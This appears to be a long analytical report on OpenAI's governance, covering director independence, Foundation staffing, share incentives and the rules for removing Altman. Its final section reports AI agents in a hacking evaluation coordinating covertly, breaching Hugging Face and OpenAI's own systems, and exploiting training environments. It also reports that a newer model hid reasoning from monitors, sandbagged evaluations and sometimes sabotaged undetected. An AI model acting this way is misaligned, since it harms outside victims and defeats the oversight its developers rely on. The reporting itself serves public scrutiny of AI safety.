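Altman is the only employee on the company's board, so eight of its nine directors pass the first part of the test. If every business tie in the table counted against a director under the second part, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would qualify, two short of the five independent directors the company needs to comply. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" for this reason. That rating depends on reading the test strictly, which a board is unlikely to do for its own members.

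Even a strict test would show only that directors are independent of the company's managers and free of compromising interests. The more basic problem is that the Foundation also has to oversee the company's board. Seligman could easily pass the test and would still be a member of the board she is supposed to oversee.

The company board's committees reserved for independent directors keep Altman from helping to set his own pay or vet his fellow directors. But the board itself decides who counts as independent, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed or of who sat on them.

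The last safeguard is yearly training for dual directors, taught in part by the company's chief compliance officer, who works for the business the directors are supposed to oversee. The training could help directors remember which duty applies at a particular meeting, but it won't do much to make them follow a duty they find inconvenient.

### Directors who do business with OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince in July 2026, describing them as leaders who had combined ambitious innovation with disciplined governance. Taylor called their experience "invaluable" as OpenAI serves more businesses and people. The announcement didn't mention that both men's companies are OpenAI customers, although OpenAI profiles the two companies on its website.

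Quartz (2026) connected the appointments of Vince and Vélez to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, and Vélez worked there and at Morgan Stanley. Those two banks are leading the share sale. Vince was also Goldman's chief risk officer, which is relevant experience for overseeing a company that could do serious harm. But Not For Private Gain had asked in November 2025 for a new director with expertise in the Foundation's safety work, and OpenAI didn't appoint one until Christiano joined.

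OpenAI generally answers concerns about its directors by saying they are independent. In describing its structure, it called every Foundation director except Altman independent, including Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. When Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, OpenAI said his experience in finance and infrastructure would help the board oversee the company's progress toward AGI. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained why the directors' business ties don't compromise their judgment.

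Some of these ties matter more than others. A few months' delay in OpenAI's next model would not threaten a bank as large as BNY, and banks have good reason to fear a model that helps criminals break into their systems. Customers also want low prices, which investors don't. Sierra depends on OpenAI more directly, because a better model improves its own product. Ogunlesi's firm has a fund that builds AI data centers, so a long pause in AI development would hurt it by reducing demand for computing power.

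Altman's position is the most awkward, since he runs the company and helps govern the charity that oversees it. He has no shares in OpenAI, but Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that his fortune is invested in about 400 other companies. If some of those companies sell to OpenAI or work with it, he can still gain from OpenAI's growth.

But a business tie doesn't predict how a director will vote. D'Angelo was already running Quora in November 2023, when he and three other directors fired Altman. He is the only one of those four still on the board.

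The Safety and Security Committee looks more independent than either full board. Altman no longer sits on it, and only D'Angelo, of its five presumed members, has a listed tie. But three of the five sit on both boards, so they could have to hold back a product they are also responsible for selling.

OpenAI has also dealt with a conflict openly. Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the US government. The Foundation disclosed this when it appointed him, and said that in his government job he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. The Foundation could have published a similar statement about Nubank and BNY.

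### A foundation staffed to make grants

Directors serve part-time, while thousands of people work at the company. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the committee therefore needed its own full-time staff and outside experts. It also called for the Foundation to have a chief executive with no ties to the company and deep knowledge of AI safety, and said Altman should be ineligible for the job.

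The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, named five senior people:

- Jacob Trefethen, who runs grants for life sciences;
- Wojciech Zaremba, who runs grants for protecting society against AI's risks;
- Anna Makanju, who helps nonprofits use AI;
- Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer;
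- Jeff Arnold, the director of operations.

Zaremba, Makanju and Arnold had worked at OpenAI, which Zaremba co-founded. None of the five has a stated role in overseeing the company.

The Foundation also began looking for an executive director who, according to Fortune (2026), would oversee its grantmaking. The post was empty in June, when Inside Philanthropy called it the most important hire OpenAI hadn't made, and was still empty in September, according to Not For Private Gain.

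In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and said it was hiring for more than 20 roles in its programs and operations. In late November it listed 14 open jobs, none of which involved supporting the Safety and Security Committee. They included an accountant, a head of communications and a program officer for AI model safety. The program officer job comes closest to oversight, but it is in the part of the Foundation that makes grants.

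Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit suggests that this is deliberate. On May 12, 2026, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it didn't, and described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

Taylor was answering a question about research, and nobody expects the Foundation to run its own laboratory. But he chairs both boards, and he gave the job of ensuring safety to the company without mentioning that a Foundation committee can overrule the company. His March update also left out oversight. He wrote that the Foundation was being built to help people use AI to solve hard problems and to prepare society for the problems AI causes. The Foundation described itself more fully when it appointed Christiano in September, saying that it controls the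 company and that its governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

The Foundation can afford to staff the committee. Twenty full-time safety reviewers at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2 percent of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend in the year after March 2026. It might not have to pay for them, because it can borrow the company's staff under a support and services agreement. OpenAI hasn't published this agreement, and Not For Private Gain rated its compliance "potentially noncompliant" because the Foundation seemed to have so little support. But the Foundation's own board makes the final decision about what support the Foundation needs. If the committee has no staff, it's most likely because the directors haven't asked for any.

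Employees borrowed from the company have a weakness as overseers, because their careers depend on the company they are checking. The same problem affects the Foundation's legal advice. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised for a lawyer to join its own legal team and serve as the nonprofit's "primary legal advisor" on governance and fiduciary matters (*Associate General Counsel, Non-Profit*, 2026). The work included handling conflicts of interest and advising on deals between the nonprofit and the company. The salary was $347,000 to $385,000, plus "generous equity".

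If the Foundation and the company disagree, the Foundation's main adviser on whether to challenge the company could be a lawyer who works for both and owns shares in the company. Lawyers must be loyal to their client whoever pays them, and sharing one saves money and is convenient when both organisations want the same thing. The Foundation may also have outside lawyers, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether its board has its own.

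Even the Foundation's spending may not be entirely independent of the company. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also backed the project, apparently with money from their businesses. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that OpenAI was using charitable money for something the company would otherwise have paid for.

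### Do the shares and the warrant reward speed?

The Foundation gets richer when the company does. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, saying the shares align incentives "around impact and growth". A more valuable stake gives the Foundation more to spend on curing diseases, but the Foundation also loses money if caution lowers the company's value. If delaying a model cut that value by $10 billion, the Foundation's 22.3 percent stake would lose about $2.2 billion, more than twice what the Foundation plans to spend for the year.

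The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this incentive could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution, and might bias the committee's decisions about releasing models.

A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing and about $730 billion in March 2026, before investors added $122 billion. If the share price rose in proportion, it then needed to grow only about 14 percent a year to complete the tenfold rise. That is demanding for a company of that size, but not absurd.

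The Foundation's payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early earns it nothing extra. Holding a model back for a month in 2026 would hardly affect the price in 2040, unless customers left for a competitor and never came back. The warrant's stronger effect is to reward risk. Suppose the directors could choose between two plans:

- a careful plan that makes the shares worth eight times their 2025 price in 2040;
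- a reckless plan with an even chance of making them worth sixteen times that price or nothing.

The Foundation's ordinary shares are worth the same on average under both plans. The warrant pays nothing under the careful plan but has an even chance of paying a lot under the reckless one.

The nonprofit had this incentive before the recapitalization, because its claim to profits above the caps was also worthless unless OpenAI became spectacularly successful. The recapitalization improved on this by giving the Foundation a large ordinary stake that it would lose in a disaster. However, that stake also means the Foundation loses billions in a merely disappointing year, when the nonprofit would previously have lost very little.

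The directors don't own the Foundation's money, so it gives them an incentive only if they care about what the Foundation could do with it. They probably do, because they have promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. A committee member might think that releasing a slightly risky model would pay for a cure for Alzheimer's. The mission-only rule excludes shareholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a shareholder. But its money exists to serve the mission, so a director could argue that the committee may consider it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that the committee must ignore the Foundation's wealth.

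### The case for shared directors

Charities that own businesses often put their own directors on the business's board. Directors who attend the company's meetings hear about problems early and know which questions to ask, whereas a completely separate Foundation board would depend on what the company chose to report. Two boards with no members in common might also give the chief executive contradictory instructions, which is presumably what OpenAI means by "fragmented governance".

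A large business under a smaller charity isn't unusual either. AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand* reports that Hemel testified in Musk's lawsuit that it is "very much the norm" for substantial nonprofits to have for-profit affiliates, and that these are often much larger than the nonprofit. His example was the Mozilla Foundation, whose affiliate makes the Firefox web browser. Hemel was charging $1,750 an hour as an expert witness, but few would dispute this point.

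Mozilla's overlapping boards are weak evidence about OpenAI. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of its corporation, so a person who sits on both boards has no outside investors to satisfy. Investors and employees own most of OpenAI's company, and its directors usually have to consider those shareholders' financial interests, which is the main reason the overlap between OpenAI's boards is a problem.

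Shared directors face more pressure to promote the company's interests at the Foundation than to promote the mission at the company, although in principle they could do either as easily. Investors, employees and customers will all complain if the company grows too slowly. The Foundation's beneficiaries are all of humanity, who can't press the directors in the same way, and the attorneys general who represent them are entitled to meet the Foundation's directors only twice a year.

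Foundation directors can also learn what the company is doing without sitting on its board, which weakens the argument that they need a second seat for inside knowledge. Kolter and Christiano already attend the company's board meetings without voting, and they owe their loyalty only to the Foundation. If four of the nine directors who sit on both boards switched to the same arrangement, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would have no duty to the company's shareholders. The Foundation could then appoint other people to the four empty seats on the company's board.

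## Can the board still remove the chief executive?

OpenAI's directors can still dismiss Altman, although a rule adopted in 2025 makes doing so more complicated. A majority of the Foundation's board can bring about his dismissal even if the company's board refuses. Making a dismissal last is harder. The nonprofit's directors had full legal power to fire Altman when they did so in November 2023, but they reinstated him four days later.

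### The firing and the revolt

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, recalled that he had been presenting this power as a safeguard that would let the board remove him if he became dangerous, whatever he did with Microsoft's billions.

The board had six members at the time. lungo's *Non-profit motives* lists three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors: D'Angelo, the tech entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. On November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman.

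*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes how Altman learned of his removal. He joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. The board's public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

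The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She quickly began trying to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

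Investors were angry but had no vote, whereas shareholders in a normal company could have voted the directors out (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's investors could only press the directors to change their minds, and the staff letter made that pressure very hard to resist. Four days after the firing, the board agreed to Altman's return.

Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor joined as part of the settlement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, answered Altman's June remark in the article by Guest and Meaker: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

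### What the former directors testified

The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched parts of McCauley's video deposition in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, who she said resisted oversight, lied, and drew complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described repeated crises caused by his behaviour and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

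McCauley joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a structure built to resist investors. But she testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. A chief executive who misleads part-time directors can avoid their oversight without defying them, because they won't know what to object to. By 2023, she said, there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business, and the stakes for safety were about to rise.

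Some employees had complained about Altman's candour years earlier. According to 中国企业家杂志's summary of Hao's book, some people on the team of Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, felt misled about the 2019 deal with Microsoft. They thought it gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them.

An outside review later concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, Stokel-Walker reports. Altman rejoined the board after the investigation, according to gizmode. The review's finding fits McCauley's testimony, but Altman's supporters can reply that a bad relationship isn't misconduct. The board didn't have to prove anything against Altman to remove him, because the bylaws that OpenAI filed with California in 2017 let it remove any officer "with or without cause".

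### Why the directors lost

Murati had brought complaints about Altman's management to the board, and in April 2026 she repeated in court that she had been concerned about how he led. But she also thought that firing him could destroy the company. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't moved quickly to bring him back. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that she was the one deciding it.

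Murati has an obvious interest in believing that she saved the company, but it was reasonable to fear collapse when nine in ten employees were threatening to leave and a giant company had offered their old boss a job. Toner's complaint is also reasonable. If Murati, as chief technology officer, had publicly supported the board on the first day, she might have kept many of those employees from signing.

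Senior leaders had told the directors that something was wrong. The directors seem to have assumed from this that those leaders would support a dismissal, but they didn't secure that support before firing Altman. McCauley testified that she and other directors later heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the firing "an evil coup". The directors had given the public one vague sentence about candour, which was a poor response to that accusation.

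Witnesses at the trial blamed the board's legal advice. Governance experts interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Evan Epstein, who directs the Center for Business Law at UC Law, told Fortune (2023) at the time that the affair was a "massive wake-up call" about how much governance matters in technology companies.

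The people whose departure could have ruined OpenAI also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They owned part of the company, and his quick return was the easiest way to protect what they owned. *Highlights musk v altman openai*, by techyes, reports that court papers unsealed before the trial show Sutskever owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when Altman was fired, though this doesn't show why he changed sides.

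### The two-thirds rule

Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire*, an item in an e-commerce newsletter, reports that firing the chief executive now takes two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. Before OpenAI rewrote its rules in October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The change became public in May 2026 through court papers from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance.

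Schizer told the jury that choosing and evaluating a chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important jobs. If the board decides that the chief executive isn't advancing the mission, it may properly dismiss him. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe.

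These were opinions about facts that Molo still had to prove. Schizer was charging $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 on the case so far. Neither point affects the two-thirds rule, which depends on the text of the bylaws.

Eight of the company's nine directors can vote on Altman's dismissal, since he is the only employee among them. Dismissal requires two thirds of those eight, so six must vote for it and three can block it. The table compares this with other votes, assuming that every eligible director takes part.

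| Who decides, and by what majority | Eligible directors | Votes needed to fire Altman | Other directors he needs on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board in November 2023, simple majority | 6, including Altman | 4 | 2 |
| Company board in May 2026, two thirds | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Company board today, two thirds | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Company board today, if a simple majority were enough | 8 | 5 | 4 |
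| Foundation board today, if it still decided by simple majority | 11, including Altman | 6 | 5 |

Altman therefore needs three allies on the company's board to block his removal. Under the old rule, he would need five on the Foundation's board. Of the eight company directors who would vote, five have business ties to OpenAI or its market, and at least three of those five would have to vote against him to remove him.

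Drecksler also reports Schizer's own, slightly different count. In May 2026 Schizer said Altman needed only two directors besides himself to keep his job. That is correct if Altman votes and removal requires two thirds of all seven directors the company then had, but not if only the six nonemployees vote. The difference disappeared in July, when the OpenAI Foundation added Vélez and Vince to both boards. With nine directors, removal takes six votes under either reading, and Altman needs three allies to prevent it.

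The new rule excludes employees from the vote and raises the threshold, but it wouldn't have prevented Altman's removal in 2023. Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, so only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would have voted, and all three wanted to remove him. Under the old rule, they also needed Sutskever's vote. Excluding employees makes dismissal easier when a board has many executives. OpenAI's board now has only one executive, so the higher threshold mostly helps Altman.

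### Going through the Foundation

The Foundation's directors can no longer fire the chief executive themselves, but they can change who votes on it. The Foundation's Class N stock lets it dismiss company directors by a vote of its own board, which under the original bylaws takes only a simple majority.

Suppose that four of the company's eight nonemployee directors want Altman out and four don't. They are two votes short. But all eight also sit on the Foundation's board, alongside Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote at the company. If those two agree that Altman should go, the dismissal could proceed like this:

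1. The Foundation's board meets, and six of its eleven directors vote to remove two of the company directors who are protecting Altman.
2. The Foundation appoints two other people to the company's board.
3. The company's board meets, and the four original directors and the two new ones provide the six votes needed.

If five company directors want to remove the chief executive, they need the support of only one of Kolter and Christiano, and the Foundation has to replace only one director. The Foundation might not have to find replacements, because if it removed two directors who opposed the move and left their seats empty, the four in favor would be two thirds of the remaining six.

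Under the old rule, any six of these eleven directors could have fired Altman. Any six other than Altman can still remove him, directly or by this route. The two-thirds rule therefore changes how much a majority has to do before removing him, but not which majorities can do it. Five company directors with no support from either Kolter or Christiano couldn't remove him, because they would be one vote short on both boards. Five votes out of eleven wouldn't have been enough under the old rule either.

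The new company directors wouldn't be legally bound to vote as the Foundation wished, but the Foundation would choose people likely to agree with it. It couldn't appoint Kolter or Christiano, because it promised the California Attorney General to keep two of its directors off the company's board. So it would have to persuade outsiders to join the board during a fight over the chief executive, or leave the seats empty.

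If a simple majority of the company's board can amend its bylaws, five directors could repeal the two-thirds rule and then fire Altman under whatever rule replaced it. It is unclear whether OpenAI protected the rule against this.

### Notice and quorum

The nonprofit's original bylaws show how quickly its directors could act. They allowed no more than seven directors, and the Foundation now has eleven, so OpenAI has changed the bylaws at least once and the details below may be out of date.

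Any two directors could call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice by phone or email. The notice had to give the date, time and place, but not the purpose. A majority of the directors in office formed a quorum, and a majority of those present decided the vote. With eleven directors the quorum is six, so Altman's allies couldn't stop a vote by staying away.

As a director, Altman would be entitled to notice of the Foundation's meeting and could vote unless a conflict of interest policy prevented him. His vote wouldn't matter much, because a majority would be six whether all eleven directors voted or only the other ten.

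If the company's board has a similar notice period, about four days would pass between the first notice and the final vote. Altman would know throughout that something was happening, and everyone else would know after the first meeting. In 2023 he had no warning and still won his job back in four days.

A majority of the Foundation's directors could move faster by acting as the nonprofit's legal members, who elect its board. The directors were the only members, and a majority of them could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or notice. Six directors could therefore remove the other five, including Altman, and meet immediately, since directors who attend a meeting normally waive their right to notice of it. They could then dismiss the company directors who opposed them, and the remaining company directors could fire Altman the same day.

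This would be legal if the old provisions still apply, but it would be close to a purge. The losing side would almost certainly sue, and employees would be even more likely to believe talk of a coup than in 2023. Directors who wanted to keep the company together would probably accept the four days.

The rule therefore delays a dismissal, which helps Altman, and makes secrecy harder. In 2023 four directors could plan the dismissal without telling the other two. Now the organisers need six votes, and any colleague they approach could warn him. If they can't persuade enough company directors, they first have to remove some of those colleagues, in public and with the staff watching.

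### Should a chief executive be hard to fire?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the rule. It isn't in the company's public description of its structure or in the California memorandum, which OpenAI signed the same month. The board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 is the obvious reason for the rule, and there is a respectable case for having it.

A sudden dismissal can do damage that a board can't easily undo. Customers stop signing contracts, rivals try to recruit the best engineers, and investors who put in billions partly because of one person want their money back. If a bare majority can dismiss the chief executive, one director who changes sides, as Sutskever did, can bring the company close to collapse twice in a week. A board that needs six votes out of eight has to convince sceptics before it acts, so it will probably have better evidence and a better explanation, and its decision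 will be harder to reverse. The directors of 2023 might have been more successful if something had forced them to prepare.

Founders of other companies often have much stronger protection. A JD Supra article on what founders should learn from Altman's firing describes contract terms that prevent a board from dismissing an executive without the shareholders' consent, as well as shares that carry extra votes. When Facebook went public in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carried ten votes each, which gave him 57 percent of the votes with 28 percent of the economic stake. No board could have removed him for long against his will. Altman reportedly owns no shares in OpenAI, and six people can dismiss him.

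But shareholders who buy into a company like Facebook are risking their own money on its founder. OpenAI's directors are supposed to protect the public from a company whose product may be dangerous, and Altman himself pointed to their power to fire him as a reason to trust it. Drecksler notes that most governance organisations see supermajority rules as a way to entrench managers, and that only just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had such rules in 2024. (That comparison is loose, because companies mostly use them for shareholder votes, such as changes to a charter.)

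McCauley's testimony suggests that directors who suspect the chief executive of misleading them may have to act before they can prove it, because he controls most of the information they would need. Requiring them to build a larger majority first gives him time to reassure the doubtful directors. Such a rule helps restrain a rash board but makes a dishonest chief executive harder to remove, and in 2023 people disagreed about which of these OpenAI had.

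OpenAI could have reduced the risk of a rash dismissal by requiring directors to hear from senior staff before voting, or to name a successor who had agreed to serve. Those rules would have dealt with what went wrong in 2023 without giving three directors a veto.

The reason for a dismissal may also matter legally. If Altman had lied to the board about a safety test, whether to keep him would arguably be a safety and security issue, so the company's directors couldn't keep him just to protect shareholders' money. They could still keep him if they thought that removing him would make the company collapse and leave AGI to less careful rivals. His supporters would make roughly this argument.

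### Who would take his side?

Altman sits on both boards but has no vote on his own dismissal at the company. His influence over the boards comes more from his long tenure than from his votes. D'Angelo is the only other director left from before the firing. The other nine Foundation directors joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back, or later. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and left in 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. As a Foundation director, Altman can also vote on who joins the company's board, which would decide whether to dismiss him.

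Directors who chose to join a company run by Altman presumably didn't expect to dismiss him, and would need strong evidence to do so. But the directors wouldn't necessarily protect him whatever he did, and D'Angelo has already helped fire him once.

Investors could only plead with the board in 2023. They now have a vote on removing directors, but using it would be a clumsy way to save a chief executive because they can't choose the replacements. Their money gives them more influence. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and once it is listed, its share price will react to a dismissal within minutes, and directors will see how many billions in market value their decision has cost.

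Microsoft could offer Altman a job again. It owns a large part of OpenAI and would lose money if the company collapsed, so it has a reason to want a quick settlement. But it also has long-term access to OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there could continue much of the same work, which makes a threat to leave more believable.

Employees would probably decide the outcome, as they did in 2023. Their power doesn't depend on Altman. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that staff used it against the company's president in October 2026. But OpenAI is much bigger now. It would be harder to get nine in ten of several thousand employees to sign a letter over a weekend, and many of the newer ones have never worked closely with Altman. Still, employees who own shares would have a lot to lose from a long fight, and might again see his return as the quickest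 way to end it.

This suggests that the two-thirds rule isn't Altman's main protection. Six directors could remove him in less than a week, and he would have little to come back to, if they had the evidence, a willing successor and the support of the senior researchers. With only the votes, they would probably do no better than the four directors who removed him in 2023.

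## Who made OpenAI slow down or change course in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, delayed one flagship model and shelved another. Managers announced or explained the decisions, and outsiders know almost nothing about the Safety and Security Committee's role in them. Even so, these events are the best test so far of whether anyone above management can stop the company, because they began with the kind of failure the committee exists to prevent.

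### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. Around 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

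The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has never publicly named the second model and has since deactivated it.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for two months. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the programmer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

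| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents start leaving messages for one another on an internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models under test reaching the open internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the hacking evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| July 4 | The agents' activity crashes an internal server; the repair happens to wipe their messages |
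| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations, and the agents soon find another way to communicate |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that autonomous agents attacked it; OpenAI asks whether it was affected too |
| July 19 | OpenAI discovers the attack on its own systems and starts revoking stolen credentials |
| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, hears that it already has, and realises that its own agents were the attackers |
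| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI worked out what its agents had done only after the victim had gone public and reported the attack to law enforcement. In its August technical report, OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI was slow partly because its monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff were using and on its biggest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had therefore judged testing a model's ability to hack to be less risky, perhaps without much discussion. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

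### Resuming the tests in July

Resuming the evaluations on July 7, three days after the crash, looks like the worst decision in hindsight. The published accounts attribute it only to the company, without naming a manager who approved it, and it is unclear whether the team running the tests needed approval.

There is also no public sign that the committee knew about the sighting in May, the alert in June or the crash in July. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so there was plenty to report to the committee. On a broad reading of its powers, the committee could have refused to let the tests resume, but only if its part-time members had heard about the problem within three days.

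An outside investigation might have cleared this up, but OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period starts on the day the evaluations resumed, so it leaves out the advice of June 27 and most of the discussion that must have come before the restart. The two organisations published a 91-page analysis, and Nolan (2026) adds in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that they had six days of access.

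OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's own investigation. In that role, the committee could have asked for a wider outside inquiry, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee did.

### The pause in August

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the remaining work case by case.

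On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

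The pause had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public while expecting no profit before 2030. But OpenAI never stopped all development. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Altman as saying that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum", but he also said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

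OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of why it paused. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On September 1, it wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to harden its training systems. Both accounts can be partly true, because the break-in showed that OpenAI's test environments leaked, and Astra's test results triggered a rule that OpenAI had written more than a year earlier.

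That rule counts in favour of OpenAI's formal safeguards, but under the framework, management makes the decisions and the committee oversees them. Altman publicly explained the August pause, so he presumably approved it. OpenAI's August 18 announcement spent more than a thousand words on how its safety practices were changing but didn't mention the committee.

According to the announcement, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams can stop an experiment at short notice. The new monitoring system alerts them when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27 the responders could let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have needed a reason to continue. This is probably a bigger improvement than a committee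 of directors could have made by meeting more often.

### Restarting the largest run

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. The run was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Ten days may have been enough, since work on the new requirements had begun in July. But outsiders can't check whether the run met them, and OpenAI didn't disclose who decided that it had. If the committee has to approve safety decisions during training, this was an obvious decision to bring to it. A training run for a more capable successor to the first Critical model is close to the situation that worries Christiano most, but he didn't join the committee until two weeks later.

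### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The delay lasted "an unspecified amount of time", according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). A limited group of business customers got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying subscribers within days. The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI reserved for selected partners.

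OpenAI had decent evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards removed, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

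However, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

OpenAI says that Astra misbehaves less, and that the evasions mostly occurred when testers asked for them. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on tests of a model that has become better at hiding things from tests. Six weeks after disclosing an incident that its monitors had missed, OpenAI released a model that its monitors could read less well. Directors considering only the mission could have decided for or against the release, but they should at least have made the decision themselves.

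It isn't known whether they did. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient for release, but didn't say who had reached that conclusion. It didn't mention the committee then or in the safety overview two days later. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and two of the company's research executives presented the model to reporters.

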